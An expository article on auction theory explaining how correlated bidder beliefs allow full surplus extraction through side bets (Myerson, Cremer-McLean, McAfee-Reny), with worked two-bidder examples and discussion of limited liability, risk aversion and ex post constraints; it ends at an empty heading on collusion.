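# Correlated private information in auctions: full surplus extraction and its robust alternatives

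## Bidders, private values and what a seller can collect

Auction theory studies how to sell something when the seller does not know how much buyers are willing to pay. It belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for the rules of an auction, a vote or a tax that work best when every participant acts out of self-interest. Economists in this field have known since the 1980s that if the bidders' private information is correlated, and the seller knows exactly how, the seller can usually collect the whole gain from the sale, as though the bidders had no private information. Brooks (2026), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, calls this a paradox, because almost any distribution of values has some correlation, yet such auctions are not seen in practice. Much of the later work, known as robust mechanism design, studies what a seller can guarantee with less exact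 knowledge.

### The parts of an auction

A seller has one object and no use for it. Each of several bidders has a value for the object, which is the most that bidder would pay. Values are private, meaning that learning a rival's value would not change a bidder's own. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, illustrates the distinction with a painting. Values are private if bidders are unsure only how much their rivals enjoy looking at it, but not if a rival might know that it is a copy, because that rival's bid would then be evidence about its quality. Bidders are also risk neutral, so they care only about their average gain. A bidder who values the object at 2 and wins it for 1.5 gains 0.5.

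A bidder's type is everything the bidder privately knows, including the bidder's value and beliefs, which are the probabilities the bidder gives to the other bidders' types. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this way of modelling information in 1967.

The surplus is the total gain from giving the object to the bidder who values it most. A seller who knew the values would charge that bidder the full amount. Otherwise, the seller has to give bidders a reason not to understate their values. The part of the surplus that a bidder keeps as a result is the information rent. Full surplus extraction means that the highest-value bidder gets the object and every type of bidder expects a gain of zero.

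In a direct mechanism the bidders just report their types, and fixed rules turn the reports into a winner and a list of payments. Such a mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth is each bidder's best choice. In the dominant-strategy version truth is best whatever the others report. In the ex post version it is best at every realised combination of types, provided the others are truthful, and in the Bayesian (or interim) version it is best only on average, given the bidder's beliefs. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, write the difference compactly. Let t be the true value, θ a false report, s the others' types, q the chance of winning and p the payment. Ex post incentive compatibility requires

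t·q(t, s) − p(t, s) ≥ t·q(θ, s) − p(θ, s)

for each s separately. The Bayesian version requires the inequality only after averaging over s, with the probabilities that type t believes. When values are private, ex post and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility come to the same thing, as Bergemann and Morris observe in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005). The reason is that any report a rival might make, honest or not, is also a report that some honest rival would make.

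A bidder can stay out of the auction and get a payoff of zero. The interim participation constraint therefore requires that no type expects to lose by taking part. The ex post constraint restricts the seller more, requiring that no type loses in any outcome. An auction can satisfy the first constraint and violate the second, because a bidder may accept a fair gamble and then lose money.

The revelation principle simplifies the search for the best auction among all conceivable ones, including those with rounds, fees and secret bids. An equilibrium of an auction is a set of bidding plans from which no bidder gains by departing alone. For any equilibrium of any auction, there is a direct mechanism with the same outcome in which everyone tells the truth. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives a short proof. The seller asks bidders for their types, then bids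 for them as their own plans prescribe for the types they report. A bidder who could gain by posing as another type could already have gained in the original auction by copying that type's bids, which equilibrium rules out. To show that no auction earns more than a certain sum, it is therefore enough to check truthful direct mechanisms.

*Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that the revelation principle holds across all environments only if the designer assumes that participants will play the designer's favourite equilibrium, and that it fails in general if the designer does not know the distribution of types. Assuming the favourite equilibrium does no harm when deriving an upper bound on revenue under a known distribution, since no other equilibrium earns more.

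### Where the difficulty lies

How much of the surplus can a seller collect when bidders' values are correlated, and how much if the seller knows the correlation only roughly?

In the textbook model, where the seller and bidders all know the exact joint distribution of types, even a small correlation between bidders' values makes full surplus extraction possible. The seller does this by adding side bets on what a bidder's rivals will report. When values are independent, bidders can keep some of the surplus. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, completely characterised the environments in which a seller can earn as much as with full information about every bidder's willingness to pay. The scheme fails when the exact correlation is not known.

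Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, describe how the field came to treat independence as the normal case. In the late 1970s Myerson had $100 to spend on Northwestern University's mainframe, and used punch cards to run three small auctions at 25 cents a run, each with two buyers and two possible values. Private information cost the seller nothing in the first two, where the values were correlated, but it reduced revenue in the third, where they were independent. Myerson built the general theory on the third and left a correlated example for the end of the paper. Brooks and Du don't defend independence as realistic, since exact independence would be an extraordinary coincidence. They think the problem with the correlated model is that the designer doesn't know which correlation holds.

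### Two bidders, two values

An auction the size of Myerson's card example is enough to follow the whole argument. Two bidders each have either the high value H = 2 or the low value L = 1, with equal chance. Their values agree with probability (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation, between −1 and 1. So both are high with probability (1 + r)/4, both are low with the same probability, and each of the two mixed cases has probability (1 − r)/4. Changing r changes only the correlation structure and leaves the marginal distribution, the distribution of one bidder's value taken alone, the same.

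Correlation also changes what the bidders believe about each other's values. A bidder with value 2 assigns probability (1 + r)/2 to the rival having value 2, and a bidder with value 1 assigns it probability (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.1 these probabilities are 55% and 45%. At r = 0 both are 50%, so a bidder's own value gives no information about the rival's.

The surplus is 1 if both bidders have low values and 2 otherwise. The expected surplus is 2 − (1 + r)/4, or 1.75 − r/4. Positive correlation lowers it because both values are low more often.

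Under the average-price rule, the higher reported value wins, and a coin toss settles ties. A winner who tied pays the value they reported, and a bidder who reports 2 and beats a report of 1 pays 1.5. Losers pay nothing. The table gives a bidder's gain from reporting truthfully and from the only available lie, for each report the rival might make.

| True value | Rival reports | Gain from the truth | Gain from the lie |
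|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | ½ × (2 − 2) = 0 | reports 1 and loses: 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | reports 1 and ties: ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | loses: 0 | reports 2 and ties: ½ × (1 − 2) = −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | ½ × (1 − 1) = 0 | reports 2 and wins: 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

Telling the truth is never worse than lying, whatever the rival reports, so the rule is dominant-strategy incentive compatible. A truthful bidder never loses money, so the rule also satisfies ex post participation. In both rows, a bidder with value 2 is indifferent between truth and lying. The seller can make truth strictly better in those rows by taking a cent off the price whenever a bidder who reported 2 wins. The low bidder still has nothing to gain from lying, and revenue falls by less than a cent.

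The seller collects 2 when both bidders have high values, 1 when both have low values and 1.5 when they differ, which is always the average of the two values. Each bidder's value has a mean of 1.5, so expected revenue is 1.5 at every r, and the seller can run the rule without knowing r.

The ordinary second-price auction, in which the winner pays the loser's bid, earns less here. It brings in only 1 in the mixed cases, and 1.25 on average at r = 0. The average-price rule can earn an extra 0.5 in the mixed cases because no bidder has a value between 1 and 2. A high bidder who pretends to be low against a low rival enters a coin toss worth 0.5 on average, so the seller can charge 1.5 for a certain win.

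### Why 1.5 is the ceiling under independence

When r = 0, Myerson's theory determines the most that any auction can earn. It uses each bidder's virtual value, which is the bidder's value minus a deduction for the rent that selling to this type forces the seller to leave to higher types. For a continuous distribution with density f and cumulative distribution F, the virtual value of v is v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). Myerson proved that when values are independent, expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, minus whatever the lowest types gain. The seller therefore earns the most by giving the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keeping it if no virtual value exceeds the seller's own value for it.

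In Myerson's example, values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The virtual value is then 2v − 100, which is negative below 50. With a single bidder, the seller does best by setting a price of 50, which brings in 25 on average out of an average value of 50. The bidder keeps half of the other 25 as information rent, and the rest is lost because no sale takes place when the value is under 50. With several such bidders, the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 50. Myerson adds that if the seller has the distributions wrong, the bidders still have no reason to lie or stay away, so the error only reduces the seller's revenue.

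Brown University's *Myerson's Lemma with Discrete Values* gives the formula for a finite list of values. The deduction from each value is the gap to the next higher value, times the probability of a higher value, divided by the probability of the value itself. In the two-bidder example, no value is higher than 2, so nothing is deducted and its virtual value is 2. For the value 1, the gap is 1 and both probabilities are one half, so its virtual value is 1 − 1 = 0. Expected revenue is therefore at most 2 times the probability that a bidder with value 2 wins. At r = 0, at least one bidder has value 2 with probability ¾, so expected revenue is at most 2 × ¾ = 1.5.

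For one bidder in any truthful direct mechanism, let Q₂ and Q₁ be the chances of winning after reporting 2 and 1, and let P₂ and P₁ be the corresponding expected payments.

- A low bidder must be willing to take part: Q₁ − P₁ ≥ 0, so P₁ ≤ Q₁.
- A high bidder must not prefer to report 1: 2Q₂ − P₂ ≥ 2Q₁ − P₁, so P₂ ≤ 2Q₂ − 2Q₁ + P₁ ≤ 2Q₂ − Q₁.

The bidder is high or low with equal probability, so the average payment is at most ½(2Q₂ − Q₁) + ½Q₁ = Q₂. This equals ½ × 2 × Q₂ + ½ × 0 × Q₁, where each term is the probability of a value, times its virtual value, times the bidder's chance of winning with that value. Adding this up over both bidders gives the bound.

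The argument used only the weak requirements, Bayesian incentive compatibility and interim participation, while the average-price rule reaches 1.5 under the strong ones. So at r = 0 the seller gains nothing from rules that rely on beliefs. In *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design*, Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2024) use linear programming to rederive Myerson's theory for finitely many values, and they find a generic equivalence between dominant-strategy and Bayesian incentive compatibility in that setting.

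At r = 0, surplus is 1.75 and the revenue ceiling is 1.5. The difference of 0.25 is the bidders' information rent, which goes entirely to high bidders, who gain 0.5 each time they meet a low one. *Tutorial on Robust Auction Design* (Brooks and Du, 2021) describes the difference between a type's value and its virtual value as the rent that this type collects. This is a little loose, because the deduction of 1 here applies to the low type, which collects no rent. The deduction measures the rent the seller must leave to a high bidder per unit of winning probability given to a low one. The seller could eliminate the rent by refusing to sell for less than 2, but revenue at r = 0 would still be 1.5, because the revenue lost when both bidders are low equals the rent saved. The low type's virtual value is therefore 0, meaning that selling to it adds nothing to expected revenue once the rent is deducted.

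The derivation uses independence only in the second inequality, which assumes that a high bidder who reports 1 has the same expected payment P₁ as a bidder who really is low. This is correct if both assign the same probability to the rival being high. At r = 0.1, the high bidder expects a high rival 55% of the time and the low bidder 45%, so a payment that depends on the rival's report can average zero for the low bidder and still be an expected loss for a high bidder who reports 1.

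## How correlated beliefs let a seller take the whole surplus

### Myerson's side bets

Myerson used this difference in beliefs in the correlated example near the end of his 1981 paper. Two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. Each bidder's rival therefore has the same value with probability 2/3. The surplus is 100 with probability 2/3 and 10 with probability 1/3, so it averages 70.

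The bidders report their values, and the seller applies these rules:

- If both report 100, a coin toss picks one of them, who buys the object for 100.
- If one reports 100 and the other 10, the high bidder buys the object for 100. The low bidder pays 30 and gets nothing.
- If both report 10, the seller gives 15 to one of them, and 5 plus the object to the other, again by coin toss.

Myerson admits that this "may seem like a very strange auction". It is easier to follow as a sale combined with a side bet. The seller always sells to a highest bidder at that bidder's reported value. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept the bet, paying 30 if the rival reports 100 and receiving 15 if the rival reports 10. When both report 10, the winner receives 15 from the bet and pays 10 for the object, so the seller pays the winner a net 5.

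For a bidder whose value is 10, the bet is fair, because ⅔ × 15 − ⅓ × 30 = 0. A bidder with value 100 who reports 10 faces the opposite odds and expects ⅓ × 15 − ⅔ × 30 = −15 from the bet. The lie also gives this bidder a chance to buy something worth 100 for 10. That requires a low rival (probability 1/3) and a won coin toss (1/2), so the chance is worth 90 × 1/6 = 15. This gain offsets the loss on the bet, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. Both types expect a gain of zero, and the seller collects the full 70.

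Myerson acknowledged that the argument relies heavily on risk neutrality and that the auction has another equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10. In that equilibrium, a bidder with value 100 gets 15 from the bet plus half of 90, for a total of 60, while an honest report would earn nothing. The seller gives away the object and 20 in cash. Other auctions that also earn 70 have honest reporting as their only equilibrium. But in this example, every auction that earns 70 sometimes requires the seller to pay the bidders. If the seller can never pay them, the most any auction can earn is 66⅔, which a fixed price of 100 with no bets achieves. The bets therefore add only 3⅓ to the seller's revenue here, although they remove the bidders' rents entirely.

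### The Cremer-McLean theorem

Myerson expected such side bets to be common whenever values are correlated. Cremer and McLean's *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985) gave general conditions under which a seller can extract the full surplus, even when a buyer's valuation depends on what other buyers know. Their 1988 paper settled the question for single-object auctions.

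The construction starts from an efficient auction in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, such as the second-price auction. A bidder of type t expects some rent v(t) from this auction. Before it begins, the seller requires each bidder to choose an entry fee from a menu. Each fee is a schedule that sets an amount for every possible combination of the rivals' reports. Once the bidder has chosen a schedule, their own bid has no effect on the fee, so honest bidding remains their best choice.

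Call each combination of rivals' reports a state. Let π(t) be the list of probabilities that type t gives to the states, and c(t) the fee schedule meant for type t. The expected fee, written π(t)·c(t), is each amount times its probability, added up over the states. Full surplus extraction requires

π(t)·c(t) = v(t) for every type t, and

π(s)·c(t) ≥ v(s) for every other type s.

The equation means that type t pays its whole rent on average. The inequality means that no other type can gain by taking type t's schedule.

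Cremer and McLean's condition on beliefs is convex independence, which means that no type's belief is a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner of the triangle stands for certainty about one state. Convex independence then means that every point is a corner of the shape formed by a rubber band stretched around all the points.

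Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, set out the standard proof:

1. Pick a type t. By convex independence, π(t) lies outside the set of all weighted averages of the other beliefs.
2. The separating hyperplane theorem provides a flat surface through π(t) that has all the other beliefs strictly on one side. The coefficients of that surface are a list of payments z(t), one per state, with π(t)·z(t) = 0 and π(s)·z(t) > 0 for every other type s. In other words, z(t) is a bet that is fair for type t and losing for everyone else.
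3. Set the fee schedule to c(t) = v(t) + α·z(t), where α is a positive number. Type t expects to pay v(t) whatever α is, because the bet costs type t nothing on average.
4. Another type s who takes this schedule expects a gain of v(s) − v(t) − α·π(s)·z(t). This is negative once α exceeds (v(s) − v(t)) / (π(s)·z(t)). There are finitely many types, so some α is large enough for all of them.
5. Do the same for every type. Each then prefers its own schedule and expects a gain of zero, and the object still goes to the bidder who values it most.

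In Myerson's example, the low type's bet z is to pay 2 if the rival is high and receive 1 if the rival is low. A high bidder who takes this bet loses 1 on average. Multiplying the bet by α = 15 raises the payments to 30 and 15.

The seller must know every π(t) exactly to find a bet that is fair for one type and bad for the rest. Bidders must be risk neutral, or a larger α would make even a fair bet unattractive. They must also be able to pay whatever α requires. The participation constraint must be interim, so that bidders commit before they learn their rivals' reports and cannot walk away from a lost bet.

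Full surplus extraction also requires that bidders not collude, since each one's report determines what the others pay. In Myerson's auction, two bidders with value 100 who agree to report 10 receive the object and 20 in cash between them. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, notes that this makes such mechanisms highly susceptible to collusion. Cremer and McLean themselves suggested that full extraction would fail if bidders were risk averse or could lose only a limited amount.

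### Dominant strategies need linear independence

A menu of fee schedules makes truthful reporting optimal only on average over the rivals' possible reports. A bidder who already knew those reports would choose whichever schedule charged the least for them, regardless of type. Myerson's auction has the same weakness. A high bidder who knew that the rival was low would gain 60 by reporting 10 and nothing by telling the truth.

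If truth is to be best whatever the rivals report, the seller can add only one schedule c to the efficient auction, the same for all types. Every type's expected fee must then equal its rent under that single schedule:

π(t)·c = v(t) for every type t.

This is a system of linear equations, with one equation for each type and one unknown for each state. It has a solution for every possible set of rents exactly when the beliefs are linearly independent, meaning that no belief is a combination of the others, even with negative weights. A weighted average is one kind of linear combination, so linear independence implies convex independence, but the converse is false. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) has an example with four signals and four states in which no belief is an average of the others, but the beliefs of types 1 and 3 have the same sum as those of types 2 and 4,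 so the four beliefs are the corners of a parallelogram. Under a single schedule, types 1 and 3 together must then pay as much as types 2 and 4 together. The seller can therefore take everything with a single schedule only if v(1) + v(3) = v(2) + v(4), but can do so with a menu for any rents.

In *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo measured how much revenue a seller can lose under the stronger requirement. They studied a single bidder whose value is correlated with a public signal that both sides see after the sale. They constructed cases with n types in which the best Bayesian mechanism earns at least (n + 1)/4 times as much as the best ex post incentive compatible one, or at least five times as much with 19 types. The signal has only two possible values in these cases, far fewer than the number of types, so linear independence cannot hold.

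### The exact bets in the two-bidder example

In the two-bidder example, each bidder has only two types, and two beliefs are linearly independent whenever they differ. One fee schedule is therefore enough at every r except zero. If the average-price rule is the efficient auction, a low bidder earns nothing, and a high bidder gains 0.5 when the rival is low, which happens with probability (1 − r)/2. The rents are therefore v(1) = 0 and v(2) = (1 − r)/4.

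Let each bidder pay A if the other reports 2 and receive B if the other reports 1. The two equations are

- for a low bidder: ½(1 − r)·A − ½(1 + r)·B = 0
- for a high bidder: ½(1 + r)·A − ½(1 − r)·B = (1 − r)/4

The low bidder's equation gives B = A(1 − r)/(1 + r). Substituting this into the high bidder's equation gives

A = (1 − r²)/(8r) and B = (1 − r)²/(8r).

At r = 0.5, each bidder pays 0.1875 if the other reports 2 and receives 0.0625 if the other reports 1. The table covers every case for a truthful bidder.

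| Own value | Rival's value | Probability, given own value | Gain under the average-price rule | Side bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.0625 | +0.5625 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | +0.0625 | +0.0625 |

A high bidder's expected payoff is 0.25 × 0.5625 − 0.75 × 0.1875 = 0, and a low bidder's is 0.75 × 0.0625 − 0.25 × 0.1875 = 0. The seller's expected revenue rises from 1.5 to 1.625, which is the whole surplus at r = 0.5. Truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy, since a bidder's own report does not affect the bet. Unlike the average-price rule, though, this auction violates ex post participation, because a bidder who faces a high rival loses 0.1875.

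The formula also works for negative correlation, where A and B turn negative, which reverses the bet. At r = −0.5, each bidder receives 0.1875 if the other reports 2 and pays 0.5625 if the other reports 1. Both payments grow without limit as r approaches zero, because the denominator contains 8r.

Myerson's example is the same problem with r = 1/3 and a gap of 90 between the two values instead of 1. The formula then gives A = 30 and B = 15, which is Myerson's side bet. Myerson attached the bet only to reports of 10 and charged high bidders the full 100. The dominant-strategy version applies the bet to both types and sells the object for 55 to a high bidder who faces a low rival. Both versions collect 70 in expectation, but a high bidder who lies against a low rival gains 60 in Myerson's auction and nothing in the dominant-strategy version.

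### When one belief is the average of others

Suppose there are two states and three types, who assign the states probabilities (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6). The middle belief is the average of the outer two, so convex independence fails. Let the outer types each have a rent of 3 and the middle type a rent of 1.

The middle type's schedule charges x in one state and y in the other. Taking the middle type's full rent requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 1, so x + y = 2. The outer types would expect to pay 0.6x + 0.4y and 0.4x + 0.6y for the same schedule, and these amounts also add up to x + y = 2. To keep both outer types from choosing it, each would have to expect to pay at least 3, so the two amounts would have to total at least 6, which is impossible. Making the bet bigger doesn't help, because it lowers one outer type's expected fee by as much as it raises the other's. As long as the middle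 type takes part, the outer types together keep at least 4 of their combined rent of 6. The seller can avoid this only by setting fees that drive the middle type away.

Whether full extraction fails depends on the rents as well as the beliefs. If the outer types have rents of 1 and the middle type has a rent of 3, the seller can take the whole surplus. The middle type pays a flat fee of 3. The type with beliefs (0.6, 0.4) receives 7 in the first state and pays 13 in the second, for an expected payment of 0.4 × 13 − 0.6 × 7 = 1. The same schedule has an expected cost of 3 for the middle type and 5 for the opposite outer type, so neither gains by switching to it. The other outer type gets the same schedule with the states swapped.

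Albert and colleagues prove that, in their one-bidder setting, a Bayesian mechanism can extract the full surplus exactly when some convex function of the belief equals the negative of the bidder's value at each type's belief. Convex independence guarantees that such a function exists for every possible set of values, but it may not be necessary for a particular set.

### Why almost all beliefs satisfy the condition

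With two states, a belief is a single number, the probability of one of them. Among any three such numbers, one lies between the other two or equals one of them, so convex independence always fails for three types. With three states, beliefs are points in a triangle, and three randomly chosen points satisfy convex independence unless they fall on one line. In general, if there are at least as many states as types, randomly chosen beliefs are linearly independent with probability one, because they are dependent only if one belief lies exactly on the flat surface determined by the others. Linear independence implies convex independence, so, as Lopomo and colleagues state, the condition holds for almost all beliefs in this case.

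Auctions normally have enough states. If each of n bidders has k possible values and no other private information, each bidder faces k to the power n − 1 combinations of rivals' values, which is at least k with two or more bidders. Independence is the extreme exception to the theorem, since every type then has the same belief. In the two-bidder example, the only exception is r = 0. Economists therefore describe the theorem as covering almost every auction, although Heifetz and Neeman (2006) dispute that reading in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*.

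### A continuum of types

Step 4 of the proof relied on there being finitely many types. If values can be any number in an interval, some types have beliefs arbitrarily close to those of type t, and there may be no finite α that deters them all. McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, showed how much a seller can still take. Their condition is the natural extension of convex independence, with an integral in place of a sum. It requires that no type's belief be an average of other types' beliefs, under any distribution over those types.

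Under this condition the seller can extract virtually all of the surplus. For any ε > 0, there is a finite menu of fee schedules that leaves every type with a gain between zero and ε, though a smaller ε may require a longer menu with larger bets. The condition is both necessary and sufficient for the seller to do this for every continuous rent function.

The three-type argument also shows that the condition is necessary. Suppose one type's belief is a weighted average of other types' beliefs, and that this type has zero rent while every other type has a positive rent. Any fee schedule this type accepts must have an expected cost to it of at most zero. The other types' expected fees under that schedule, averaged with the same weights, are therefore also at most zero. Since their rents are positive, no menu can push their average surplus below a fixed positive level.

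McAfee and Reny show that the condition is sufficient because it lets the seller build, around each type, a fee schedule whose expected cost is close to zero for that type and high for types further away. Plotted against type, this cost is U-shaped. The seller raises each schedule until its lowest point equals the rent there, then offers the bidder a menu of them. The bidder chooses the schedule with the lowest expected cost. With enough schedules on the menu, that cost follows the rent function as closely as the seller likes.

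McAfee and Reny also show that strong positive correlation is not enough for full extraction. Suppose type t, a number between 0 and 1, believes that the rival's type s has density 1 + (2s − 1)t. Higher types always expect higher rivals, but the density equals (1 − t) × 1 + t × 2s, so each intermediate type's belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of types 0 and 1. The expected fee under any schedule is therefore linear in t. The lowest of several linear functions is concave, so the seller cannot fully extract rents that are strictly convex in t. With density t·s^(t−1), the condition holds, and fees that are quadratic in s are enough.

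A seller who can extract virtually all of the surplus can't always extract all of it. Lopomo and colleagues give an example that satisfies McAfee and Reny's condition, but in which no menu, not even an infinite one, extracts everything. Beliefs lie along a curve that starts out pointing directly away from its far end and then bends round to reach it. Suppose the type at the start has a lower rent than every other type. A bet that is fair for this type and doesn't favour its close neighbours can't cost the type at the far end anything on average, because the far end lies in the opposite direction from those neighbours. The far type can therefore pay the low fee meant for the first type and keep the difference between that fee and its own rent.

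Gizatulina and Hellwig (2015) prove that the condition holds for a generic set of models with a continuum of types, where generic means typical in a precise mathematical sense.

### What follows for mechanism design

The method works even when nothing is being sold, since it needs only a rent that varies with beliefs and an outcome to bet on. In Neeman's example, two people must decide whether to pay for a public good that each values at 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the values are independent and the good costs between 2/3 and 1, no voluntary scheme provides it every time it is worth having, because each person would rather let the other pay.

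Now suppose the two values agree with probability 2/3. Neeman takes a scheme in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy and which provides the good whenever it should. When the good costs 0.9, the scheme leaves a high type with an average gain of about 0.57 and a low type with an average loss of 1/6, so low types would refuse to join. A bet on the other person's report solves this. Each person receives 0.9 if the other reports low and pays 1.3 if the other reports high. On average, the bet gives a low type 1/6, which covers the loss, and takes a high type's rent of about 0.57, so both end at exactly zero.

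McAfee and Reny apply the same idea to bargaining between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value. A broker promises each side the full gain from trade, so both are willing to trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does. The broker therefore pays out twice the gain from the trade. If both sides' beliefs satisfy the condition, the broker can recover nearly all of both payments through entry fees and keep almost the whole gain.

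McAfee and Reny write, in a remark that Neeman quotes, that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". Much of the theory explains institutions as a compromise between efficiency and the rents that private information creates. With Myerson's reserve price of 50, for example, the seller turns away a bidder willing to pay 49 in order to charge others more. When values are slightly correlated, the same theory predicts that the seller sells every time and collects the whole surplus through bets. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, call this a puzzle for mechanism design. It suggests that private information is often worthless to the people who have it and that complicated random contracts are typically best for the designer. They find both predictions unrealistic.

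## Why tiny correlations need huge bets

### The jump at independence

In the two-bidder example, side bets let the seller extract the whole surplus, 1.75 − r/4, whenever the correlation r is above 0. The maximum revenue therefore rises towards 1.75 as r shrinks, but drops to 1.5 at r = 0, where the bidders' values are independent.

A small correlation can be worth so much only because the bets are large. High and low bidders differ by only r in the probability they assign to facing a high rival. If the two outcomes of a bet are s apart, the bet costs a high bidder r × s more on average than it costs a low one. The seller wants the bet to cost a low bidder nothing on average and a high bidder the whole rent of (1 − r)/4, so s must equal (1 − r)/(4r), which roughly doubles each time the correlation halves.

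| r | Whole surplus | Bidder pays if the rival reports 2 | Bidder receives if the rival reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.625 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.725 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.7475 | 12.50 | 12.25 |
| 0.001 | 1.7498 | 125.00 | 124.75 |

For small r, both payments are close to 1/(8r). At r = 0.01, the seller of an object worth at most 2 collects about 27 when both values are high, loses about 23.5 when both are low, and collects 1.75 when they differ. The average is 1.7475, only 0.2475 more than the average-price rule earns with no bets.

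*Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts* (Arya, Demski and colleagues, 2009) gives the formula for any two values. With values 1 and 2, the paper's auction is the average-price rule plus these bets.

Moving r from 0 to 0.01 shifts only half a percent of the probability from the mixed cases to the matching ones. Revenue never reacts like this when there is only one buyer, who has no rival to bet on. Hart and Nisan prove in *The Root of Revenue Continuity* that a small change in the distribution of one buyer's values can change the best revenue only slightly.

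The jump also occurs outside auctions. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies a government that asks two people how much they value a public good and taxes them for it. If the valuations are positively correlated, the government can provide the efficient amount and leave neither person a rent, but the taxes go to plus or minus infinity as the correlation vanishes. With no correlation, it has to leave a rent to people with high valuations, and it provides less of the good to reduce that rent.

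### A limit on losses

In the proof of the Cremer-McLean theorem, the seller can scale up a bet without limit. Suppose instead that no bidder can lose more than K, because bidders have limited cash or can default on larger debts.

The seller starts from the average-price rule and charges each bidder K when the rival reports 2. A low bidder will join only if the seller also pays K(1 − r)/(1 + r) when the rival reports 1. A high bidder's expected loss on this bet is

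½(1 + r)·K − ½(1 − r)·K(1 − r)/(1 + r) = 2rK/(1 + r).

There are two bidders and each is high half the time, so revenue rises by the same amount, to

1.5 + 2rK/(1 + r),

until it reaches the whole surplus at K = (1 − r²)/(8r). With K = 1, revenue is 1.68 at r = 0.1, out of a possible 1.725. At r = 0.01 it is 1.52, out of 1.7475. It falls smoothly to 1.5 as r goes to zero, so the jump disappears. The cap still leaves room for full extraction when the correlation is strong enough, which for K = 1 means r above about 0.123.

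No other auction gets around the cap when r is positive, because a high bidder can copy a low one. If the low bidder at least breaks even and never loses more than K, a high bidder who copies loses at most 2rK/(1 + r) on the bet, on average. Copying also gives the high bidder an even chance, when the rival is low, of buying at a price a low bidder would accept, which is worth (1 − r)/4. The high bidder must therefore keep at least this gain minus the loss on the bet. The seller could remove the gain by refusing to sell when both bidders report 1, but this would destroy (1 + r)/4 of surplus to save (1 − r)/4 of rent.

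Robert (1991), in *Continuity in auction design*, showed that full extraction fails under limited liability, the general name for such caps. Kosmopoulou and Williams (1998), in *The robustness of the independent private value model in Bayesian mechanism design*, find a similar result for efficiency. Under independence, some problems have no mechanism that is efficient, breaks even on average, and keeps everyone willing to take part. A little dependence makes such a mechanism possible, but only with large payments, so the impossibility still holds under a small amount of dependence if payments have a fixed bound. Kosmopoulou and Williams take this as support for assuming independence.

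With more than two states, it matters how the bet's payoffs vary across states, as well as how large they are. Danau and Vinella, in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, study contracts with one agent whose type is correlated with a public signal. A natural lottery rewards each type for one signal and punishes it equally for all the others, which keeps each loss small. Earlier work found that this lottery is the most likely to deter small lies under limited liability. Danau and Vinella find that larger lies are harder to rule out, mainly because of the intermediate types.

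### Risk aversion

A risk-averse bidder must be compensated to accept even a fair bet. Suppose a low bidder is mildly risk-averse, wanting 0.05 to accept a coin toss that wins or loses 1, and that this risk aversion does not depend on wealth. At r = 0.01, the bidder would want about 6.3 to accept the side bet, far more than the 0.2475 the bets add to revenue. At r = 0.5, the same bidder would want less than 0.001.

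Robert showed that risk aversion, like limited liability, prevents full extraction. Laffont and Martimort explain that both limit the payments a seller can usefully impose, and with bounded payments the seller's revenue cannot jump when private information goes from independent to slightly correlated.

Both objections are weak when correlation is strong. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, quotes Jacques Cremer as saying privately that he would not sell anything through one of these auctions, and adding, "The puzzle is to understand why". Cremer rejected very high payments as the explanation, because correlation is often quite high and sellers still use ordinary formats such as the first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid. The two-bidder example supports him, since at r = 0.5 a bidder willing to pay 2 for the object risks losing only 0.19.

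### No losses in any outcome

Ex post participation is the cap with K = 0, and it rules out full extraction at every level of correlation. A bidder who can never lose money and whose average gain is zero must gain exactly zero in every outcome. Full extraction would therefore have to charge each winner their full value and losers nothing, but a high bidder would then gain (1 − r)/4 on average by reporting 1.

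In the two-bidder example, the formula gives 1.5 at K = 0. The average-price rule is therefore the best the seller can do for every r ≥ 0. This removes the jump, but the seller also no longer benefits from positive correlation.

Correlation can still be valuable under this constraint in richer settings, because a type that keeps a rent can bet it. The seller can pay out the rent only when rivals make the reports that this type expects and an imitator does not. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026) cites a result on sellers who hold a signal about the buyer's value. Full extraction is impossible in general if the buyer can never lose, but a seller who hides the signal can earn arbitrarily many times as much as one who reveals it.

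### Collusion

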